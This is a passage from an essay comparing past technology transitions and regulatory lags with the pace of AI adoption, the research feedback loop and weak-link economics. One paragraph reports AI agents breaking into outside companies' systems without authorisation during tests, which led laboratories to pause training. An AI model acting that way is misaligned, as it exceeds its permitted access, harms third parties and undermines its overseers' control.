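| The vote | 1832: about one man in five in England and Wales can vote | 1928: women can vote on the same terms as men | 96 |
| Schooling | 1833: first state grant for school buildings | 1880: attendance becomes compulsory up to age ten | 47 |

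Machines were only one cause of these reforms. Campaigners had demanded a wider vote before there were many factories, and churches competed to run schools. But the order of events supports Ogburn's point about who makes the law. The first Parliament elected after the reform of 1832, which had given Manchester its own members, sent inspectors into the mills. Most mill workers still could not vote and depended on allies such as Lord Ashley, a Tory aristocrat, to speak for them.

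Average real wages also began to rise clearly at about this time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the laws from that of a growing economy. Still, the record shows that legislation was part of Britain's adjustment. Lawmakers had to draft rules, find out how owners got around them and revise them.

### Nuclear weapons

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. The harm was immediately clear, and no industry or customers yet depended on the bomb. By Collingridge's reasoning, this should have been the best time to control it.

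Rivalry between countries can delay a rule even when everyone understands the danger, as it did with nuclear weapons. In June 1946, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The authority could inspect any country, and no government could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither government would risk disarming before the other, so the plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

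The agreements that followed were narrower:

1. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promoted civil nuclear power and checked that countries did not divert the material to weapons. At first it could inspect only where a government had agreed to it.
2. The test ban of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British tests in the air, under water and in space. Fallout from an American test had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, which made the harm hard to deny. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections, while each could detect the other kinds from a distance.
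3. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their weapons and committed its other members to do without. From 1972, the IAEA began to inspect all the nuclear material that such members declared.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so control was incomplete, but it did limit their spread considerably. Two features of the technology made this possible. The first bombs took about $2 billion and well over 100,000 workers, a scale only governments could manage, so a treaty had to bind only a few dozen parties. A bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which don't occur in nature in useful amounts and have to be made in reactors or large enrichment plants. The IAEA can therefore keep accounts of the material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb, and designs its inspections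 to detect if that much goes missing.

The largest AI training runs also need rare equipment and huge, visible buildings, so inspectors could in principle count data centres in a similar way. However, most of the equipment belongs to private companies, which have customers to keep. Because inspectors could not count copies of a finished model, they would have to enforce an AI treaty modelled on the nuclear ones before training ends, whereas IAEA inspectors can still find enriched uranium years after it was made.

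### Where nuclear limits stand in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, and that Washington let the treaty lapse without formally answering. Russia says it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does.

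Verification under New START failed before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The newspaper also described the expiry as the end of more than five decades of binding limits, but those limits were not continuous. The limits in SALT I, the first agreement, expired in 1977, its successor never took legal effect, and the next treaty to cap long-range missiles came into force only in 1994. The two governments have therefore gone without binding caps before, though each then faced only one rival of similar size.

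Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, cites estimates of about 4,600 Russian warheads and more than 600 Chinese ones, compared with 3,748 American ones at the last official count in 2023. China is on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030. He proposes that all three countries promise to stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The last figures that Washington and Moscow exchanged, from September 2022, were 659 and 540 respectively, and he estimates China's total at about 492. No country would have to dismantle anything, and the launchers could be counted by satellite. Lewis offers the promise as a way to gain time, and concedes that it would cap launchers and not warheads, so China's stockpile could still grow.

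On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association noted in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. Eighty-one years after Hiroshima, the legal limits on the two largest arsenals are weaker than they were ten years ago. Measuring the lag only up to the first enforced rule leaves out this weakening, because rules do not always last once governments have made them.

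### The internet

In 1995, the American government handed the internet's main traffic over to commercial carriers, and the European Union adopted a directive on personal data, with older company and government databases in mind. The press began to write about cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a visitor, only in 1996, so the first rule came before the harm. When the directive took effect in 1998, national data-protection authorities had a rule that applied to websites.

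The EU's data protection directive came early but was weak. In 2018, Britain's regulator fined Facebook £500,000 for failing to protect users' data. This was the largest fine the old law allowed, and less than the company earned in ten minutes. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in May 2018, raised the maximum to 4% of worldwide turnover. By then tracking paid for much of the web, which made it hard to control, as in the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Many sites met the new rules with a consent banner and carried on much as before.

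Lawmakers made the opposite choice about harmful content. A 1996 American law and a 2000 European directive shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted. This helped new companies grow, but it also meant Facebook and YouTube had billions of users before Europe gave them wider duties. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 made the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, and the European Commission could enforce it from 2023. The Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

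Even a strong law depends on the will to enforce it. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a digital markets law related to the AI Act, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that Europe would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

### AI law in Europe

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft sorted systems by use and set strict duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which could be used for all of these, so legislators had to add them before the law passed. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

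| Part of the Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

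The later dates come from a package of amendments described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package sped up the new bans but delayed other rules by a year or more. The duties that the Commission thought of first will therefore be among the last to apply. One of them requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's rights beforehand. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking for comments on the form they should fill in.

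For general-purpose models the Commission's powers are considerable. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay €600 million. The Commission first used these powers on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after getting them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of formal questions about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The duty to publish had then applied for a year. (Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027, so some of the companies may not have broken the law.)

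The EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a large staff compared with four inspectors for 3,000 mills, since only a few companies build the most capable models. But AI evaluators depend on those companies for much of their evidence, whereas a factory inspector could walk in and see children at the machines. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

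By 24 November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including their number and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk also reported that Brussels was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress would make one easier to reach. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen expected that to take time.

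### American states, a voluntary accord and the laboratories' pauses

Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI, so states have acted first, as they did on workers' compensation. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, usually within fifteen days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for such reports. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure and don't give officials the EU's power to take a model off the market.

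At the federal level, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An outside auditor may still be useful, because lawmakers could later use the auditor's findings to decide what to require.

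The companies' own pauses in 2026 came much faster than any law. During a security test in July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had suspended part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside systems during tests, stopped some evaluations and training for several weeks. After further incidents, OpenAI said in September that it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

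These decisions took days or weeks, partly because the people who saw the problem could also stop the work. No mill owner or parliament of the 1830s reacted as quickly to a newly discovered harm. But the companies also decide when a pause ends, and their competitors don't have to join. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). A pause can give governments time to write rules, but it helps only if they use that time.

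### The lags compared

The table lists the clearest cases. For AI, it uses 2023 as the year harm was recognised, because governments held their first summit on the safety of advanced models that year.

| Harm | First use | Recognised harm | First rule | First enforced rule | Years from harm to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in British cotton mills | 1771 | 1784 | 1802 | 1833 | 49 |
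| Disease in British industrial towns | no clear date | 1832 | 1848 | 1866 | 34 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1968 | 1972 | 27 |
| Fallout from nuclear tests | 1945 | 1954 | 1963 | 1963 | 9 |
| Misuse of personal data online, EU | 1995 | 1996 | 1995 | 1998 | 2 |
| Harmful content on large platforms, EU | 2004 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 7 |
| General-purpose AI models, EU | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | 3 |

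The apparent trend in the last column, that governments have learned to respond faster, depends on the dates chosen. Other dates are just as easy to defend, and they change the result completely.

| Case | Different choice of date | Lag in the first table | New lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton mills | Start from Parliament's inquiry of 1816 | 49 | 17 |
| Cotton mills | Start from the inquiry of 1832, which heard from former child workers | 49 | 1 |
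| Personal data | Count only a law with heavy fines, from 2018 | 2 | 22 |
| Platforms | Use Germany's law of 2017, enforceable from 2018 | 7 | 2 |
| AI | Start from 2016 reports of biased risk scores in American courts and end with the EU's high-risk duties in 2027 | 3 | 11 |
| AI | Count Italy's use of privacy law to block ChatGPT in 2023 | 3 | 0 |

The lag for cotton mills ranges from one year to 49, or to 62 if one counts from Arkwright's first mill. When the lag depends this much on how one counts, no trend across seven cases is reliable. The adaptation claim needs a measurable rate of adjustment, and the historical record does not contain one for law.

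Recent lags would look shorter even if government had not improved, because less time has passed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a lag measured from then cannot yet be much longer than four years. A table made in 2026 can include all the slow British cases, but not an AI harm that has to wait until 2060 for a rule. The table also leaves out old harms that never got a rule.

The delay between a technology and its regulation may also be better measured by how much the technology changed than by years. Between 1784 and 1833, the amount of cotton that British mills used grew roughly twentyfold, or between four and five doublings. METR's time horizon for the best AI models doubled at least eight times in the three years to March 2026. The first figure measures the size of an industry and the second measures what a machine can do, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the factory inspectors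 of 1833 found machines that a mill owner of 1784 would mostly have recognised, while the Commission's evaluators are dealing with AI agents that hardly existed when lawmakers first drafted the Act.

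## Arguments for and against AI moving faster than past transitions

If firms and governments take as long to adapt to AI as they did to steam and electricity, most of its effects will arrive over decades, however quickly the models improve. That forecast depends on whether the causes of past delays also apply to AI. People who expect AI to move faster point to several differences. The most important is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI.

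### The "normal technology" argument

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but "on the timescale of decades". Their argument has four steps:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies.
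2. The main cause was that, as the essay puts it in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change".
3. AI has to pass through the same kinds of people, organisations and institutions.
4. AI will therefore take decades too, even if its capabilities improve quickly.

In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divided the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then find uses for the products, and finally everyone else adapts. Better models speed up this process only where model quality was limiting it.

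Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) makes the same inference from Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, which pumped water out of mines. Someone who predicted at the time that engines would make horses obsolete would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries later.

The historical evidence supports the first step better than the second, because much of the delay for steam came from expensive, inefficient engines rather than slow organisations. A technology that improves faster should shorten that kind of delay.

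In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument and said it doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They were puzzled that readers found their original essay more convincing after a disappointing release from OpenAI, because they expect slow effects either way. They also described their view of how technology affects society as almost a tautology for readers who share it. But their forecast that these effects will take decades is not a tautology, because it would be wrong if large productivity gains spread through most industries within a few years.

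Several replies accept much of the economic argument. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual impacts would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. It still considers Narayanan and Kapoor probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that the systems Narayanan and Kapoor foresee would be too strange to call normal, which is more a dispute about the word than the timing. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* points out that a slow transition can still be a bad one, because the harm from large technological changes can last for generations, as it did for Britain's hand spinners.

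### Devices that people already own

AI runs on phones and computers that people already have, so companies can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day they release it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this difference from earlier technologies but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. People who bought dial-up internet access in the 1990s had often waited years for prices to fall and had practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime, whereas people now get access to AI before they learn to use it. They add that AI adoption feels much faster than it is because people constantly have to decide whether to use it for something.

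Their figures show that use can lag far behind access. Almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, less than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

But the figure for thinking models also suggests that some delays can end suddenly. Use of these models rose sharply when OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which chose between models automatically. The obstacle had been the need to choose a model, rather than a skill that takes years to learn. A developer can remove that kind of obstacle in one release, but it cannot change a hospital's liability rules that way.

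Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They note that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million, so the early rush of curious users had slowed. But the slowdown did not last, and by October 2025 ChatGPT had four times that many users. The growth in users is now hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about what people use ChatGPT for and how often.

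### A technology for mental work

Electric motors replaced other sources of power, and power looms replaced one kind of manual work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI differs from such machines because it may cover most or all kinds of mental work. If so, AI might also be able to do the jobs that people who lose one office job would normally move to.

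This is a good reason to expect a given speed of adoption to harm workers more, but a weaker reason to expect faster adoption. A technology that suits every office can start spreading in all of them at once, but banks, hospitals and courts each have to work out their own way of using it, and they compete for the same specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the steps that AI is good at, so the slowest steps are often ones that regulation or other outside limits hold back. In law and scientific research, they think competition can also cancel out the gains. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many pages, neither is better off and the judge has more to read.

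Amodei also expects AI to weaken the organisational barriers. New companies can help old ones install AI, or take their customers if they refuse. That would resemble French cotton spinning, where new mills replaced badly designed old ones. If AI makes it cheaper to start a company, this replacement could happen sooner. AI can also do part of the reorganising by writing the software that connects it to a firm's existing systems.

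AI can do less about disagreements over who should bear a cost or give up authority. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see how much the delay costs. People know how to replace the system but have not agreed to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that OpenAI sends engineers to help customers, such as the tractor maker John Deere, use its models. If AI could already reorganise firms by itself, OpenAI would have less need to send people.

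### When AI research would speed itself up

No earlier general-purpose technology could do most of the research needed to improve itself. If AI can, this *research feedback loop* might accelerate the development of better models even if the number of human researchers stays the same.

Suppose AI does all the research on AI, using a fixed number of computers. Each time better algorithms halve the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many researchers. But the next improvement is usually harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much the algorithms' efficiency rises when *cumulative research effort* (all the research done so far) doubles. In the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months in each case.

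| Doubling cumulative research multiplies efficiency by | First doubling of efficiency | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the middle row, the second doubling takes twice as much research as the first, but twice as many AI researchers are available, so it takes the same time. In the top row, the second doubling takes four times as much research, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. The number of researchers grows faster than the research required only in the bottom row, where progress is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinite efficiency after 41 months. Progress therefore speeds itself up only if doubling cumulative research more than doubles efficiency.

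The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't follow. Replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large increase in research at first, but the increase would fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

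AI does not have to do all the research for the loop to matter. Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. In their model it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

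They estimated the numbers as follows:

- The return to research is about 1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and the quantities of researchers and computing power have also grown about threefold a year.
- The extra capability from better algorithms is about 6.5. On past trends, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient has the same effect as 2.7 times as much computing power, which adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
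- The extra research effort from better AI therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% for each point on the index.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point. By this estimate, Anthropic would be past the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

### Evidence on the research feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with what Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, the engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Passing it would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

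The result is sensitive to the inputs. The first row below is their estimate, and the others each change one assumption.

| Assumption | Needed gain per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 9% |
| Engineers became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| The fourfold gain all came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |
| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, not 3 times | 7% | 9% |

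Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a survey by METR found gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers. They also think each new point now adds more than earlier ones did, which is the possibility in the third row. The tenfold figure in the last row comes from a 2026 estimate that they cite but don't use. However, research inputs have also been growing faster. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for ruling out acceleration.

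A feedback loop can also speed up progress without sustaining itself. With their estimates, the product is about 0.56. An outside improvement of one unit then leads to a further 0.56 units, which lead to 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this distinction with a reproduction number, like the one used to tell whether an epidemic will grow or die out. It adds that progress can be rapid below the threshold of one, and that a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. The faster growth in AI capabilities since 2024 is therefore weak evidence for or against a self-sustaining loop.

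Other evidence suggests that AI contributes more to research than it did a year ago, but research as a whole has sped up much less than some of its parts. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index, based on ratings by its own models, in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Despite this increase, Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up.

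These results fit together if the remaining human work limits the pace. Even if the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did all of it instantly, the work would go only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That is true if the phrase means AI helps build better AI, but that help isn't evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

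Cunningham and colleagues describe several limits that could stop the loop even after AI becomes good at research:

- Researchers have to test ideas. By one estimate, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. More AI researchers might just make a longer queue for the same computers.
- Some improvements in algorithms may bring large gains only on very large training runs, so progress could stall if companies stopped adding computing power. Opposition from local residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
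- AI may be good at improving some algorithms and bad at improving others. A piece of software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold.
- Progress may stay narrow. AI could become much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without becoming much better at management or nursing.

The last possibility matters most for the pace of disruption. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI, so capabilities could accelerate in that narrow area while the rest of the economy changed at an ordinary speed. But AI with those skills might also discover a better way to learn, which could then improve its other abilities.

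Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because AI systems cannot remove outside limits by improving their own design. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve self-improvement. This is a substantial concession because it makes their forecast of slow change depend partly on the technical question they had hoped to set aside.

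### Weak links

A *weak link* is a step that cannot be sped up and so limits the gain from speeding up all the others. The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though nearly everything else worked.

Suppose a report takes eight hours to write and two to check. If AI makes the writing instant, each report takes two hours of work instead of ten, so the same staff can produce at most five times as many. They reach that limit only if all the writers can become checkers. If checking requires a licence that only the existing checkers have, output may not rise at all.

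The same calculation applies to a whole economy if its tasks depend on one another in this way. When a share *s* of all the work becomes free, output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level.

| Share of work that becomes free | Highest possible output (old level = 1) | Extra growth a year, if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5% |
| 80% | 5 | 8.4% |
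| 95% | 20 | 16% |
| 99% | 100 | 26% |

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so by this calculation an unlimited free supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones as observing that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is not 100 million times as productive.

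Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used a model of this kind to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth since the 1950s. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) puts their estimate at around half. The contribution is this large because, for a typical task, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. At that rate, a machine that only matches a worker when a firm buys it will be about 2.4 times as productive as the worker after thirty years.

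Automating a task brings little benefit at first, because the machine is barely better than the person. Most of the benefit comes later, as the machine improves. This explains part of the delay in past transitions without assuming that organisations were slow to adapt. AI would follow the same pattern, but with a much shorter delay if it improves much faster than earlier machines did.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. For example, people still have to decide which hypothesis a computer should test, however quickly it does the calculation. As the table shows, automating the first 80% of the work raises output fivefold at most, while going from 80% to 99% can raise it another twentyfold. Weak links therefore delay an acceleration but can make it more sudden.

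The model's forecasts vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites one in which output is 4% higher by 2040, which adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes Jones's fastest scenario, in which every task improves as quickly as computer chips have and annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. The post's own forecast is at least 30%, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. The dispute is therefore more about how long the last weak links will remain than about whether weak links exist.

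Evidence from software in 2026 is consistent with weak links, since AI raised coding activity far more than it raised releases. Another example is Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and co-authors noted that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long, and that Google had not said how much work went into it. Some of the human effort may have moved from writing code to writing instructions. Narayanan, Kapoor and co-authors still counted the result as more evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

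A limit such as fivefold assumes that the process keeps the same steps, but redesign can remove a step. When AT&T installed mechanical switching, callers no longer needed operators to connect their calls. Similarly, a firm might stop writing reports that existed mainly so that one department could inform another, though a hospital probably cannot drop the step in which someone takes legal responsibility for an operation. Such redesign requires reorganisation, so the arguments from weak links and from slow organisations partly overlap.

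### A century of inventions in a decade

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has said that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across mental tasks) could be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", unfolding over a decade instead of a century (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). He was more cautious in August 2025, saying "maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*).

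Hassabis's comparison could mean several things in economic terms. British output per person grew by about 1% a year between 1850 and 1913, a rate that makes people 2.8 times as rich over a century. Achieving the same gain in a decade would require income per person to grow by about 11% a year. Ten times that gain in a decade would require about 34% a year. If "ten times" instead means ten successive centuries of such growth in a decade, income per person would have to grow by about 176% a year. The comparison is a guess about the effects of a kind of AI that does not yet exist. Hassabis expects that reaching it will take several major advances, including systems that keep learning and plan over long periods.

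*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, imagines a century's worth of inventions arriving in ten years and asks whether institutions would speed up too. On that scale, the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the destruction of Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis to about 31 hours. People would still need to sleep, argue and check what their rivals were doing. If a government took three years to go from recognising a harm to enforcing a rule, technology would advance in that time by as much as it used to in thirty years.

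AI could speed up some of this work by drafting laws, summarising evidence and monitoring whether companies comply. But it cannot bring forward the next election, and people may not trust a decision they had no time to understand.

The thought experiment is less plausible for inventions that depend on the same slow institutions. Doctors can still need five years to learn whether a drug prevents relapse, and engineers still have to build and test a new reactor. A decade might therefore bring a century's worth of designs, but far fewer working products. The exceptions are inventions that need little testing, construction or permission, such as software.

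Weapons are another exception, because the people who use them may ignore the rules. Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits. Damaging a single link can make a whole chain fail. A criminal could disrupt the financial system by finding one serious flaw in a bank, without having to automate the bank.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The history of slow adoption is therefore no reassurance about misuse. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about risk, writing that cars changed the world but "did not transform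 themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". They want governments to strengthen defences across society. That may be the right policy, but building those defences requires the same institutions whose slowness leads Narayanan and Kapoor to expect gradual economic change.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

People who agree on the history can still make different forecasts about AI, depending on which group of past cases they compare it to.

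| Comparison class | Past cases | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computing | Decades until the full effect on productivity |
| Changes in the basis of the economy | Farming, industry | Much faster growth in the end, after a very long transition |
| Software for devices that people own | Web browsers, phone apps | Wide use within a few years, with an uncertain effect on output |
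| Weapons | The atomic bomb | A sudden increase in danger, without wide adoption |

Ben Garfinkel distinguished general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence: A Historical Perspective*, a 2023 handbook chapter. General-purpose technologies are fairly common and change many industries. Revolutionary technologies are much rarer and change the basis of production, as crops did in the Neolithic Revolution and steam in the Industrial Revolution. AI might be revolutionary if it removed the economy's dependence on human labour. Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode also puts AI in the revolutionary class.

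However, this class contains no fast transitions. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took more than a century. Anyone who uses this class to predict faster growth also has to assume that transitions are getting shorter, and two cases are very little evidence for such a trend.

Baily and colleagues compare generative AI with the microscope, as well as with the light bulb and the dynamo. The microscope represents inventions that make research more productive. Such a tool might change the economy mainly through the discoveries people make with it, so its effects could be large but slow to appear.

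The way historians select cases also biases the record. They call something a general-purpose technology only after it has changed many industries, so a list of such technologies cannot show how likely a promising new one is to succeed. It can show at most how long success took, and only for a handful of cases. If steam, electricity, computing and AI were four random draws from the same class, AI would have a one-in-four chance of having the shortest delay. The claim that AI will take decades because the other three did is therefore weaker than it sounds, even if the comparison is valid.

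Brianna Rosen, who studies technology and security policy, has warned against comforting analogies. Comparing AI to electricity is comforting partly because people know how electrification turned out. Alarming comparisons have the same problem, since someone who expects a catastrophe can always choose the atomic bomb as the precedent.

Makrehchi matches each comparison to a particular question, which avoids having to pick one class for AI as a whole. Factory electrification is a reasonable guide to how long firms take to rearrange their work, but not to how soon people can try a new model. Computer chips may be the closest case for the research feedback loop. Each generation of computers helped engineers design the next, but companies still had to hire more and more researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate, so better tools alone did not produce a self-sustaining acceleration.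 However, people still did the essential parts of that research, and no past case shows what would happen if they no longer had to.

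## Forecasts made during earlier transitions and forecasts about AI

People living through earlier transitions had to judge how fast change would come without hindsight, as we do with AI today. In the best-known cases, forecasters who assumed that growth would continue at about its recent rate did better than those who reasoned from a machine's promise or its early faults. Most AI forecasters have so far underestimated how fast capabilities would improve, but few forecasts of AI's effect on the economy can be checked yet.

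### Ricardo, Keynes and the automation scare

The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machines would benefit every class. He changed his mind in 1821, in a chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*. He gave the example of an employer with £20,000:

1. The employer has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000.
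2. One year, half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce goods worth £7,500.
3. The employer spends £2,000 on himself as usual, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages.
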